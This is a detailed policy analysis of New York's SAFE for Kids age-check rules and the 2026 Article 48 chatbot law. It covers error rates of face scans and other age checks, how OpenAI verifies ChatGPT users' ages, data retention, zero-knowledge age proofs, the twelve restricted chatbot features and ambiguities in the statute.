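The rules set no limit on false rejections, which is their most important gap for adults. Certifiers must measure these errors, but no rate disqualifies a method. Rescorla and Cooper had asked for a limit across all of a platform's methods, but the attorney general's office did not adopt one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute believes this encourages operators to choose methods that are more likely to turn adults away. A company breaks the law if it admits too many minors, but if it offers an appeal, the only consequence of rejecting too many adults is that they are annoyed.

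If the check wrongly classed 5 percent of adults as minors, a rate chosen purely for illustration, 50,000 of every million adults who took it would have to appeal or go without the feed. How many would give up is uncertain. In its November lawsuit over the age checks, NetChoice, a trade group for social media companies, quotes the state's own estimate that 25 percent would be deterred. If a quarter of the 50,000 gave up, 12,500 adults would lose a feature the law allows them, and 37,500 would appeal. If a quarter of the full million gave up as soon as they saw the request for a check, 250,000 would lose the feature, far more than would lose it because of errors.

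The errors would fall unevenly across the million. Rescorla and Cooper cited an Australian test in which Yoti's face scan wrongly rejected 53 percent of 18-year-olds but nobody aged 22 or over. With a similar method, nearly all the people appealing would be aged 18 to 21.

How much an appeal helps wrongly rejected adults depends on the method it uses. Rescorla and Cooper had warned that a platform could comply with the proposal by offering a non-ID method that rejected many adults, then asking those adults for ID. The final rules limit this tactic by requiring the appeal to have a route without ID too. But that route could also reject many people, because the rules don't cap its false rejections either. A 19-year-old who looks young and has never had a credit card might fail a face scan, fail an email lookup on appeal, and then have to choose between showing ID and using the minors' feed.

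Overall, the Knight-Georgetown Institute still called the rules a solid foundation. It credited the attorney general's office with considering the burden on adults, citing the non-ID alternative and the presumption of adulthood. It recommended that future rules require several age-check methods as a minimum and limit both kinds of error.

New York's rules will produce some of the evidence needed to set a limit on false rejections, because certification reports must include false rejection rates and platforms must count attempts and results each month. But neither the reports nor the platforms' own evaluations have to be public. The Institute argued that outside researchers will therefore be unable to judge whether the system works, and that future rules should require publication.

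### What platforms must delete and what they must keep

Platforms may collect only the minimum information needed to determine a user's age and may use it only for age checks or parental consent. They must delete it or remove the identifying details immediately afterwards, according to PRIVO. EPIC had objected that removing identifying details is not enough, but the attorney general kept that option.

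Other records last much longer. Test results, reports and certifications for the age-check method must stay on file for at least ten years. Platforms must keep records about individual users for at least five years. These show that the platform tried a method on the user, which method succeeded, the date, and whether the user is an adult or a minor. Inside Privacy's list also includes "information collected for compliance with these requirements", a broad phrase that is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. On the more natural reading, a selfie taken on 3 February 2027 would be deleted almost at once, but the record that the user passed a face scan that day would remain until at least 2032.

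Users cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted data, and Rescorla and Cooper observed that companies do not always do what they promise. They preferred a technical safeguard, the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique with which a phone could prove to a platform that its owner is over 18 without revealing the owner's age or identity. The proposed rules allowed platforms to use it as their non-ID method. Rescorla and Cooper wanted the attorney general to require it once one of the two leading mobile operating systems supported it. ZwillGen noted that the final rules do not mandate any specific technology.

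### How companies and campaigners responded

Companies that sell age checks liked the final rules as much as the draft. Lulham told Biometric Update that the ceilings for 16- and 17-year-olds and the annual independent tests were "pragmatic", and that ease of use for adults should also be a priority. He welcomed the option to use methods other than ID, which include the email checks that Verifymy sells.

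Common Sense Media (2026), which had campaigned for the SAFE for Kids Act and led a coalition that commented on the draft, called the final rules "groundbreaking". It described the age-check standards as strong and reasonable and mentioned the limits on collecting and keeping personal data. The statement, which included praise from a pediatricians' group and Mothers Against Media Addiction, was mostly about children's sleep and compulsive use.

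The main attack was NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, a statement released the day after the rules. It complained that the attorney general's announcement quoted praise from Yoti, the Age Verification Providers Association and the Age Check Certification Scheme, all of which profit from the services that the rules require. The vendors do have a conflict of interest, but NetChoice has an equally clear one because it speaks for companies that would have to comply. The vendors' approval is decent evidence that they expect to sell products that meet the standards, but it is little help in estimating how many adults those products will turn away.

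NetChoice also argued that no company can measure in advance whether users will spend 20 percent of their time on addictive feeds, which leaves the attorney general to decide afterwards who broke the law. This is a bigger problem for new or fast-changing services, since established platforms can look at their past figures. NetChoice further argued that annual testing and ten years of record-keeping burden small companies most. That is plausible, because much of the cost of a test does not depend on how many users a platform has. Of these two objections, only the second matters for chatbots, because the 20 percent test does not apply to them.

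NetChoice also said that families should decide about screen time and that the state should spend its money on prosecuting people who harm children. The SAFE rules let parents decide whether their child gets a personalized feed, but a parent must pass an age check before allowing it.

NetChoice's privacy objection bears most directly on adults. The group claimed that every user must hand over "sensitive identifying information", which someone must store, creating a target for hackers and a way to track people's activity online. This overstates what the rules require. People content with the chronological feed don't need to take a check, an email lookup reveals much less than a passport scan, and the platform must not keep the selfie or document in identifiable form once it has served its purpose. But the five-year records still show who took a check and when, and an adult who wants the personalized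 feed has to trust both the platform and any outside company it uses to delete the rest.

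## What tests and early use have shown about age checks, 2025 and 2026

New York's SAFE rules cap the share of minors an age check may let through but not the share of adults it may turn away. The number of adults who fail therefore depends on how well the available methods work and how cautiously companies set them. Evidence comes from US government tests of face scans, an Australian trial of many products, and the age checks that chatbot companies already run.

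### Face scans in the US government's tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, tests software that estimates age from a face. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on about eleven million photographs of people of known age. The photographs come from visa applications in Mexico, police mugshots, US immigration offices and border crossings. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) presented the first results, and its August 2025 update compares 33 algorithms. NIST last updated the figures on 29 July 2026, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026).

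In the August 2025 update, the most accurate algorithm was wrong by 2.2 years on average, and the least accurate by 5.9, for people aged 18 to 24 photographed at immigration offices. A two-year error can make a 19-year-old look like a minor, though it makes no difference to a 40-year-old. Rescorla and Cooper pointed out that even the best algorithms had a more than 25 percent chance of putting a 17-year-old at 18 or over. New York allows at most 15 percent, so companies need a cutoff above 18, called a challenge age. Rijo describes a challenge age of 25 as standard for a legal limit of 18.

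The table shows the share of people that four of the algorithms each estimated to be 25 or older. A 17-year-old estimated to be 25 or older counts as a false acceptance, while an 18-year-old estimated to be under 25 has to try another method.

| Developer | Aged 17 | Aged 18 | Aged 19 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 4.0% | 7.6% | 12.0% |
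| Yoti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| ROC | 6.8% | 10.4% | 18.7% | 27.7% |

With Yoti's algorithm, about 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds would have to try another method. All four algorithms stayed well under New York's limits for 16- and 17-year-olds, so a company might be able to lower its challenge age and turn away fewer adults.

With the challenge age set at 25, 15 of the 33 algorithms met New York's ceilings on the share of 14- to 17-year-olds let through, if 14- and 15-year-olds count equally. The other 18 let through more than the permitted 2 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds, though 11 of them met the looser ceiling for 17-year-olds. The limit for younger teenagers may therefore determine how high companies set the challenge age, and so how many 19-year-olds fail.

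Adults as a whole do much better. If every age from 18 to 71 is weighted equally, Yoti's algorithm would send 5.3 percent of adults to another check at a challenge age of 22, 9.2 percent at 25 and 21.6 percent at 31. At those same challenge ages, the share of minors aged 13 to 17 who got through was 4.8, 1.6 and 0.1 percent, in an average that gives older teenagers more weight. A chatbot whose adult users are younger than the general adult population would send a larger share of them to another check.

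### Differences by sex, origin and individual face

Most of the algorithms mistook girls for adults more often than they did boys. Yoti's algorithm put 5.6 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 at 25 or over, compared with 0.8 percent of boys. Error rates also varied by region of birth. One Innovatrics algorithm put 4.8 percent of all 17-year-olds at 25 or over, but 17 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa (give or take four points) and 1.4 percent of those born in East Asia. That algorithm would meet New York's 15 percent ceiling overall but probably exceed it for the girls born in East Africa. The NYC Health Department had feared this could happen.

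The effect is likely to be the reverse for adults, because the software turns away fewer adults from a group that looks older to it. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, an algorithm from the company Entrust wrongly rejected 12.8 percent of men, about twice the rate for women (6.0 percent), according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article does not give the challenge age, so these rates cannot be compared with the ones above.

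Biometric Update reported that average errors and gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms. There is still no single best product. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, Singal (2026) found that the rankings change with the ages and groups tested, the image resolution and the challenge age. A New York operator would need results for people like its own users, at the challenge age it plans to use.

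Some people look older or younger than they are, to software as well as to other people. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000. The first six algorithms all overestimated his age by around five years. If several companies' software can consistently overestimate one person's age, it can probably consistently underestimate another's. A 23-year-old whose age the software underestimates would gain little from appealing a failed scan by taking a second company's scan.

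Hanaoka and colleagues tested prototypes on photographs taken mostly by officials, not finished products in people's homes. They did not test whether a person could pass by trying again in better light, or whether a teenager could pass by wearing makeup. Photo quality affects accuracy. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error of Yoti's algorithm rose from 3.3 years on immigration office portraits to 4.3 years on webcam pictures from the border. The six regions of birth that NIST compares are all in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, so the regional figures do not cover people born in the United States, who make up most of New York's population.

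### The Australian trial

The Australian Government published the final report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial in 2025. The government says the trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including document checks, age estimation and age inference. *Part A*, the report's main volume, concluded that age checks can be "private, robust and effective".

The detailed findings are less reassuring for young adults. Biometric Update reported that the trial described a "grey zone" of about two to three years on either side of an age limit, where systems are less certain. Based on figures that Rescorla and Cooper collected, Yoti's face scan would turn away 365 of every 1,000 adults spread evenly over ages 18 to 21, though it turned away nobody aged 22 or over.

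The scan in the Australian test failed 32 percent of 20-year-olds, compared with the 76 percent that Yoti's algorithm put below a cutoff of 25 in the NIST tests. The Australian test almost certainly used a lower cutoff, because a cutoff of 25 would have failed some 22-year-olds and none failed. Published error rates are hard to compare or interpret without the cutoff, and Rescorla and Cooper asked New York to require certification reports to state it.

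The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, which covers face scans and similar methods, found many systems broadly fair, but some were less accurate for non-Caucasian users, older adults, and women near the age limit. Vendors also had too little data on Indigenous Australians.

The trial's main conclusion deserves some caution. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which wrote the reports, earns money from certifying age checks, and NetChoice has complained about the scheme's interest in New York's rules. The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group critical of the trial, noted that the scheme said its report was not "a final or exhaustive assessment" of long-term performance. The trial is good evidence that working products exist, but weaker evidence of how many adults in New York would fail a check or give up on it.

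### What happens when an adult tries several methods

Adults who fail a face scan may pass another kind of check, because the methods fail for different reasons. The figures below come from Rescorla and Cooper.

| Method | Adults for whom it fails |
|---|---|
| Face scan (Yoti, Australian trial) | 53% at age 18, 50% at 19, 32% at 20, 11% at 21, none from 22 |
| Email lookup (Verifymy's own figures) | Ages 18 to 24: 11% of men, 18% of women. Ages 25 to 29: 25% of men, 23% of women |
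| Government photo ID (2020 US survey) | 15% at ages 18 and 19, 4% at 20 to 24, 5% at 25 to 29 |

A 27-year-old whose email address has no useful history can almost certainly pass the face scan. An 18-year-old has a harder time with the face scan, the email lookup and the ID check. If failures were independent, about 95 of every 1,000 18-year-old women would fail both the face scan and the email lookup, and about 14 of those would also lack a valid ID.

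The true numbers are probably higher. Someone without a driver's license or passport is less likely to have the loans and utility accounts that an email lookup relies on. The email figures also cover everyone aged 18 to 24, and an 18-year-old has had less time than a 24-year-old to build those records. Still, the estimate suggests that adding methods would help young adults a great deal, but the SAFE rules generally let a company offer just one method, as long as it isn't government ID.

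### Age checks that chatbot companies already run

OpenAI announced on 20 January 2026 that it was rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system uses the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use their account and the account's age. This is age inference in New York's terms, and Biometric Update also classed it that way. Most people don't have to do anything and may never notice the system.

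A 34-year-old tutor in Queens who spends her afternoons asking ChatGPT about high school algebra might look like a student to OpenAI's age-prediction system. If the system flags her as possibly under 18, her account stays open but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play, graphic violence, and content promoting unhealthy dieting, among other things. She gets an email and a prompt to verify her age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If she passes, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting her age. If she ignores the request, she can keep using the teen version.

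The age prediction can change, so an adult who has used the full version for a year may lose it. OpenAI lets adults who lose it verify their age at any time. For other adults, whether verification is available depends on the account.

OpenAI concedes that its age-detection system "is not perfect" but does not give an error rate in its explanation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, many of whom objected less to the extra step than to handing over more personal details to correct the company's mistake. Android Authority wrote that a similar system at YouTube had wrongly caught "countless" adults. These reports show that errors happen, but not how often. On services with so many users, even a very accurate system would misclassify and annoy many adults.

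New York's certification requirement would produce the missing number, though the company would not have to publish it. If a system like OpenAI's passed certification, the burden on adults could be light, because many long-standing users could keep the restricted features without sending anyone a selfie. New users would be less likely to avoid that step, because a new account has almost no history to judge. If the system could not meet the accuracy limits, OpenAI would need another method for everyone who wanted those features, probably one like Persona's.

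The benefit to minors depends on how well the teen version works. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that in one test, a tester posing as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and ChatGPT sent the parent no alert. Some other safeguards worked. Common Sense Media campaigned for Article 48, but a missing alert is a fairly clear failure.

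Fowler argued that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these problems. Under that policy, errors would harm adults more. A 20-year-old whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a minor now loses some features, but would then lose access to the whole chatbot until they passed a check.

### What happens to selfies and IDs

OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. The SAFE rules set a stricter deadline, requiring that the data be deleted or stripped of identifying details immediately after the check.

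Keeping IDs for a week leaves a lot of documents in storage on a busy service. If 10,000 people a day uploaded an ID and the company kept each one for the full seven days, it would hold about 70,000 at any moment. In October 2025 Discord disclosed the best-known exposure so far, in which ID photos of 70,000 users may have leaked. Rescorla and Cooper cited this case to support their warning about companies' promises.

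The Discord case supports the critics' privacy claim for document checks. It is much weaker evidence about email lookups, which create no copy of a passport to steal. One incident also doesn't show how often collected IDs leak, because nobody has published how many IDs companies collected for age checks without a leak.

Rescorla and Cooper warned that age estimation and age inference, which don't use ID, often still give the operator enough information to identify the user. A clear selfie may match photographs elsewhere online, and an email address often contains a name.

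Many companies encrypt each user's record with its own key and delete the record by destroying that key. This leaves unreadable data behind but saves them from rewriting years of files. Rescorla and Cooper wanted the proposed rules to accept this practice, as long as nobody could recover the information.

### How to prove an age anonymously

A 30-year-old man in Rochester who wants to use a chatbot's restricted features could prove his age with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that he is over 18.

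1. An organization that already knows his date of birth, such as the motor vehicle department, puts a digital credential on his phone. It adds a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the department can produce.
2. The chatbot's website asks his phone for proof that he is over 18 and sends a random number with the request.
3. The phone uses the credential and the random number to compute a proof. The proof confirms that the department signed the credential and that the date of birth is at least 18 years ago, but it does not reveal the date, his name or the signature itself.
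4. The website checks the proof with the department's public key, which it already has. It does not contact the department, so the department never learns that he uses the chatbot.

The random number stops anyone from copying an old proof and using it again.

A simplified method, less private than a full zero-knowledge proof, shows how someone can prove a minimum age without giving their age. It uses a one-way function, *f*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The department picks a secret random number, *s*, and stores it on the man's phone. Because he is 30, the department applies *f* to *s* 30 times and signs the result.

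To prove that the man is at least 18, the phone applies *f* to *s* only 12 times and sends the website the resulting number together with the signed result. The website applies *f* to that number another 18 times. If this produces the signed result, the man is at least 18. The website cannot work backward to *s*, so it cannot determine whether the phone applied *f* 12 times or 40, and therefore cannot determine his age.

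A 17-year-old cannot cheat, because the department would have applied *f* only 17 times before signing. The phone would need a number one step before *s*, and finding it would mean reversing *f*.

In this simplified version the signed result is the same every time, so it acts like a serial number. Two websites that compared their records could tell that they had the same visitor, and the department could recognize him if a website shared the result. A full zero-knowledge proof avoids this by hiding the signed result and looking different each time. Rescorla and Cooper consider such proofs the most private option for age checks that a website carries out.

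Age credentials don't solve every problem. A chatbot company may still be able to identify a user from an email address or a credit card on the account. A teenager can borrow a parent's unlocked phone. A credential based on a government ID doesn't help young adults who have no such ID, unless a bank or another organization that knows their age can issue one instead.

Availability is the other obstacle. In December 2025 Rescorla and Cooper still considered it too early for New York to require such proofs. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona offers only part of the protection these proofs would. OpenAI does not see the ID, but Persona does, and Persona knows the check is for ChatGPT. OpenAI may also receive the user's full date of birth. OpenAI lists only a live selfie and a government ID as ways for a misclassified adult to correct the mistake.

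## What the signed law requires, October 2026

Governor Hochul signed the chatbot bill on 28 October 2026, less than a week before she stood for reelection. Gioino (2026) reported in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* that reining in large technology companies was a key part of Hochul's campaign. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at the signing Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Hochul said the law would end minors' access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

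Hochul's press release acknowledged the effect on adults, explaining that a company must confirm that someone is an adult before offering that person the restricted features (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026). Other parts of her description were less exact. The release promised at least one age check that does not "depend solely on a government ID" (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026), but the final bill had dropped the word "solely". Hochul also said that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health, but the law restricts using such information later, not storing it (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026).

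### Which companies, chatbots and users the law covers

Article 48 applies to any person or business that provides a covered chatbot to a user in New York. It sets no minimum size, so a student who puts a companion bot on a public website for fifty people is an operator, as OpenAI is. A fitness company that builds its coaching app on a licensed model is also an operator, and Brinsa warned such companies not to assume that compliance is only the model maker's problem. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, noted that the law does not expressly ban running a model privately. Someone who runs a model on a laptop for personal use is both provider and user, and the definition of a covered user excludes anyone acting as an operator.

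The law has three exemptions. Two cover chatbots offered solely for customer service and those offered solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. Taken literally, that is a hard test for anything built on a general-purpose model. An airline's booking assistant would fail it if a customer could talk it into writing a poem. The third exemption, for systems that a business uses internally, has no such limit, so a 17-year-old intern could ask the office chatbot about anything.

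The user's physical location decides whether the law applies. It covers a 15-year-old from New Jersey who is visiting Manhattan, but not a New Yorker on vacation in Florida, even if the operator's office is in Brooklyn. The law does not specify how operators should locate users, and it has no exception for honest mistakes. A teenager in Albany whose VPN makes a phone appear to be in Ohio is still a New York user, so an operator could break the law without knowing it had a user in the state.

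### The twelve restricted features

The New York State Senate's text defines the restricted features as design features that do any of the following "at any point" in a conversation:

1. Suggest that the chatbot is human or alive, or has human emotions, as in "I missed you today". This includes playing a fictional human character.
2. Imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority, as in "speaking as your therapist".
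3. Present something as the chatbot's own opinion, or make an emotional appeal, even if the user asked for it.
4. Flatter the user or agree in order to please.
5. Bring up the user's feelings without being asked, or go further into them than the question requires.
6. Use health details or other personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.
7. Mislead minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine without feelings.
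8. Simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation.
9. Endorse, promote or help with suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, illegal drug or alcohol use, or substance abuse.
10. Encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid getting help from professionals or suitable adults.
11. Keep the user engaged at the expense of the chatbot's own safety guardrails.
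12. Produce, describe or help with sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The eighth restriction has no content until the attorney general writes regulations. Most of the others can be violated without bad intent. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The sixth restriction may bar the chatbot from using what the child said the day before to warn them.

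Hochul's press release did not mention opinions, flattery or engagement, according to Bot Mutiny. Opinions and flattery matter a great deal to adults because they are part of ordinary conversation. Few adults will mind if a chatbot can't encourage them to keep secrets, but many ask one which of two job offers to take. The law's opponents argue that such categories are too vague, or that the state may not restrict them at all.

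Article 48 lifts all twelve restrictions once an operator has properly established that a user is an adult, but other laws still apply to the material on the list. Child sexual abuse material, for example, remains a crime. Article 48 also expressly leaves Article 47 in place, so companion products must still have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must still remind adults who pass the age check that the companion is not human.

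### The two conditions

Section 1801 lets an operator provide a restricted feature only if it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not one. A company that never asks about age will lack that knowledge about nearly every user, but it still fails the second condition. The law therefore requires checks on adults, even though it defines "covered minor" by actual knowledge.

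According to Fox Rothschild, most other states' laws on companion chatbots protect minors only when the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. Under that standard, a 50-year-old who asks about mortgages and knee pain would probably never see an age check. In New York, she has to complete one if she wants the chatbot's opinion on which mortgage to choose.

The second condition is ambiguous when an age check is inconclusive. The operator must determine that the user "is not a covered minor", and a covered minor is someone the operator knows to be a minor. On a literal reading, an operator that runs a check and learns nothing has met the condition, because it still does not know that the user is a minor. But that reading would make "determine" almost meaningless, since a very poor check would meet the condition as easily as a good one.

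The SAFE for Kids Act presumes that a user is an adult if compliant methods have not identified the user as a minor. Article 48 has no such presumption. It adopts the "methods" permissible under the earlier act and its regulations, but it is unclear whether the presumption counts as part of a method. A regulation could settle this. If the presumption does not count, a 19-year-old with a blurry selfie and a new email address might need to show ID to use the restricted features.

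Article 48 also doesn't let parents consent to the features it restricts. Under the SAFE for Kids Act, a parent can let a 16-year-old have a personalized feed, and under the 2026 Safe by Design Act, a parent can turn on a platform's built-in AI companion. If a gaming platform's companion falls under both the Safe by Design Act and Article 48, a father could turn it on for his daughter, but it still could not flatter her or claim to be her friend.

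### Five cases

The table applies the two conditions to five situations. The 16-year-old appears twice because the result depends on whether the age check identifies him as a minor.

| Situation | Does the operator lack actual knowledge that the user is a minor? | Has it used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor? | May it provide the restricted features? |
|---|---|---|---|
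| Adult passes an age estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult refuses every check | Yes | No | No |
| 16-year-old claims to be 18 and takes no check | Yes | No | No |
| 16-year-old claims to be 18 and passes a check by mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it learns his age |
| User is not logged in | Usually | Only if it can link the visitor to a check | Usually not |
| Operator removes the features for everyone | Usually | No | It provides none, so it needs no check |

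Suppose a 35-year-old woman in Syracuse takes a selfie and the software estimates her age at 33. The operator may turn on the restricted features, and Article 48 does not require it to check her again. But the law refers to users, not accounts, and if her 13-year-old son picks up her tablet, the operator has not checked him. The text leaves open whether it must. An operator would argue that one check per account is enough, because otherwise it would need a new selfie every time the device might have changed hands.

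If the software instead estimates her age at 17 before the SAFE rules take effect, she can try the operator's other method, because the fallback standard requires operators to offer a choice. Article 48 itself gives her no right to appeal and sets no limit on how many adults a check may reject. Women of 35 will seldom need an appeal, but people aged 18 to 21 often will, and they may also have more reason to want these features. A study by the research organization Rand, which Yanes cited, found that 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

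A 52-year-old man in Utica who refuses every age check may keep using the chatbot without the restricted features. If he mentioned his diabetes yesterday, the chatbot must not use that fact when he asks for a dinner recipe today, so he has to repeat it. It also must not tell him which recipe it prefers.

The operator could also shut the man in Utica out altogether. The SAFE for Kids Act does not allow a social media platform to exclude minors because their parents have not consented to a personalized feed, as ZwillGen noted. Article 48 has no similar protection for people who use a chatbot without its restricted features. An operator that doubts it can suppress every compliment might require an age check for any use of the chatbot, although the statute does not, and the man would then lose all access if he refused.

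A 16-year-old cannot get the restricted features by typing a false birth date, because neither the fallback standard nor the SAFE rules accept a user's own claim to be an adult. If a face scan mistakes the teenager for an adult, the operator may legally provide those features.

That lasts until the operator gains actual knowledge of his age. Article 48 does not define "actual knowledge" further, but the SAFE rules proposed in 2025 offer a guide. Kelley Drye listed four sources of such knowledge: a minor's own statement that the platform could reasonably link to the user, the result of an age check, data held for commercial purposes that would reveal the user's age if put through an age check, and a good-faith conclusion from other reliable evidence. If the boy tells the chatbot that he turns 17 next month, an operator following that list should switch the features off. If he only asks for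 help with high school chemistry, the operator has little more than reason to suspect that he is a minor.

The law covers people who use a chatbot without logging in, because the definition of a covered user does not mention accounts. The operator must leave the restricted features off or ask for a check on each visit, unless it can recognize a visitor who has already passed one. An adult who avoids accounts for privacy may therefore have to choose between repeated checks and the limited version. A reusable proof of age on the person's phone would help if the operator accepted it.

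Finally, an operator may remove the restricted features for everyone in New York and check nobody's age. Section 1801 prohibits providing the features, and Article 48 does not separately require an age check. Popular AI described the operator's choice as taking the features away or finding out who is an adult. If operators remove the features, adults don't have to submit selfies or IDs, but they can't use the features either.

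This option still leaves the operator at risk of penalties, because language models do not follow instructions perfectly. Suppose a chatbot has 2 million conversations a day in New York, and its filters miss a restricted output in one of every 100,000. If each of those 20 outputs counted as a violation, the maximum penalty, at $25,000 each, would be $500,000 a day. If the operator had also checked users' ages, and adults accounted for 90 percent of the conversations, the outputs shown to those adults would be lawful. The expected number of violations would fall to two a day, and the maximum penalty to $50,000. So even a company that wants to remove the features has a reason to check adults' ages.

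According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that it is unclear whether a single slip violates the law. The words "at any point" suggest that it could. But the law restricts "design features", and an operator could argue that a single reply its own filters should have blocked is an accident, not a design feature. That argument seems strong for a rare error but weak for one the operator knows about and doesn't fix.

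### The fallback standard and the gap in dates

Article 48 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the SAFE rules on 25 January. For the 24 days in between, the fallback standard in section 1804 applies, so operators must offer at least two reasonable methods of checking age and may not take a user's word that they are an adult.

The fallback standard has no accuracy limits, certification requirement or right of appeal. An operator could launch an uncertified face scan on 1 January, alongside a document check, and argue that both were reasonable. From 25 January, any method would also have to satisfy the SAFE rules. Article 48 does not specify whether the operator must then recheck a 40-year-old who passed the uncertified scan on 10 January. Section 1801 requires that the operator "has used methods that are permissible", and the present tense of "are" gives some support to the view that it must.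 The safest course for an operator, and the least annoying for its users, is to start with a method that is already certified.

The text that Hochul signed gives a start date of 1 January 2027, as do the reports by Levy, LaCasse and Yanes, but the date may change. Bot Mutiny mentioned a news report that gave 1 June 2027, which the site could not reconcile with the bill. It also noted that the Senate's page lists an approval memo, which might change the date. If lawmakers postponed the law until June, the SAFE rules would already have been in effect for four months and there would be no gap.

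The law is less clear about when the fallback ends. Section 1804 applies "to the extent" that the attorney general's regulations under Article 48 "or" her age-check regulations under the SAFE for Kids Act are "not in effect". The "or" is ambiguous, so the fallback could end when either set of regulations takes effect or only when both do.

The fallback can be read two ways. It applies either when neither the SAFE rules nor rules under Article 48 are in effect, or when at least one set is not in effect. A landlord's note telling tenants to use the space heater "if the boiler or the heat pump is not working" probably means when neither works, because either one is enough to heat the building. A note telling them to call the guard "if the front door or the back door is not locked" means when either is unlocked. The two readings of the fallback give different results when exactly one set of rules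 is in effect, which will be the case on 25 January unless the attorney general issues rules under Article 48 before then.

| Rules in effect | Standard if either set of rules ends the fallback | Standard if both sets are needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, as from 1 to 24 January 2027 | Fallback | Fallback |
| SAFE rules only | SAFE rules | SAFE rules and fallback |
| SAFE rules and Article 48 rules | Both sets of rules | Both sets of rules |
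| Article 48 rules only, because a court has blocked the SAFE rules | Article 48 rules | Article 48 rules and fallback |

For adults, the main difference is whether they can choose how their age is checked. The SAFE rules generally let a platform offer only one method, as long as it does not require government ID. If the fallback ends on 25 January, a chatbot operator could drop its second method and rely on face scans alone. If the fallback continues, the operator must keep offering at least two methods. It might have to do so indefinitely, because section 1803 provides that the attorney general "may" issue rules under Article 48 and sets no deadline.

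The argument that the fallback ends early is somewhat stronger. A fallback normally fills a gap, and the SAFE rules contain a complete standard for age checks. The phrase "to the extent" also suggests that the fallback covers only what other rules leave out. Fox Rothschild read the provision as temporary, applying before regulations are available. But the literal words also fit the longer duration, and an operator can satisfy both readings by keeping two methods. Press accounts of the signing described the choice of methods as a plain requirement and did not mention that it might last only 24 days.

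### What would follow if a court blocked the rules

The SAFE rules face a legal challenge. A ruling against them would not by itself end age checks for chatbots, because the fallback applies when the rules are not in effect. An adult in New York would still have to pass a check to get the restricted features, but the standard would be looser and the adult would be guaranteed a choice of two methods.

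A narrower order would be harder to apply. If a judge's order protected only a trade group's members from enforcement by the attorney general, the rules would remain in effect for other companies. Section 1804 does not specify whether the rules would count as "in effect" for the members. The phrase "to the extent" could support treating members and other companies differently.

A court could also strike down only part of Article 48, because the act provides that if a court finds any clause invalid, the rest survives. The court could remove the flattery restriction and keep the one on encouraging self-harm. It could also remove the second condition in section 1801 and keep the first. Operators could then offer the restricted features to anyone they did not know to be a minor, and adults would rarely need a check. New York would have an actual-knowledge law much like the ones Article 48 was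 meant to go beyond.

### Deleting the data

An operator may use information collected for an age check only for that check, and must delete it immediately after the attempt. This duty continues after 25 January because it has its own subsection in section 1804, without the words that make the fallback temporary.

Persona keeps ChatGPT users' selfies and IDs for up to seven days, and the rule would probably require it to delete them sooner in New York. The text also refers only to deletion, whereas the SAFE rules let platforms remove identifying details and keep the rest. The attorney general might try to allow the same for chatbots by regulation.

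The duty to delete applies only to information collected "for the purpose of" determining age. An operator that estimates age from a user's past conversations collected those conversations to run the chatbot, so it would not have to delete them. The result of a check is also arguably different from the information that went into it. If a user uploads his driver's license, the operator must delete the image, but it can probably keep a note that he is an adult. Otherwise it would have to ask for his license every time he returned, and it would have no evidence of the check if the attorney general asked.

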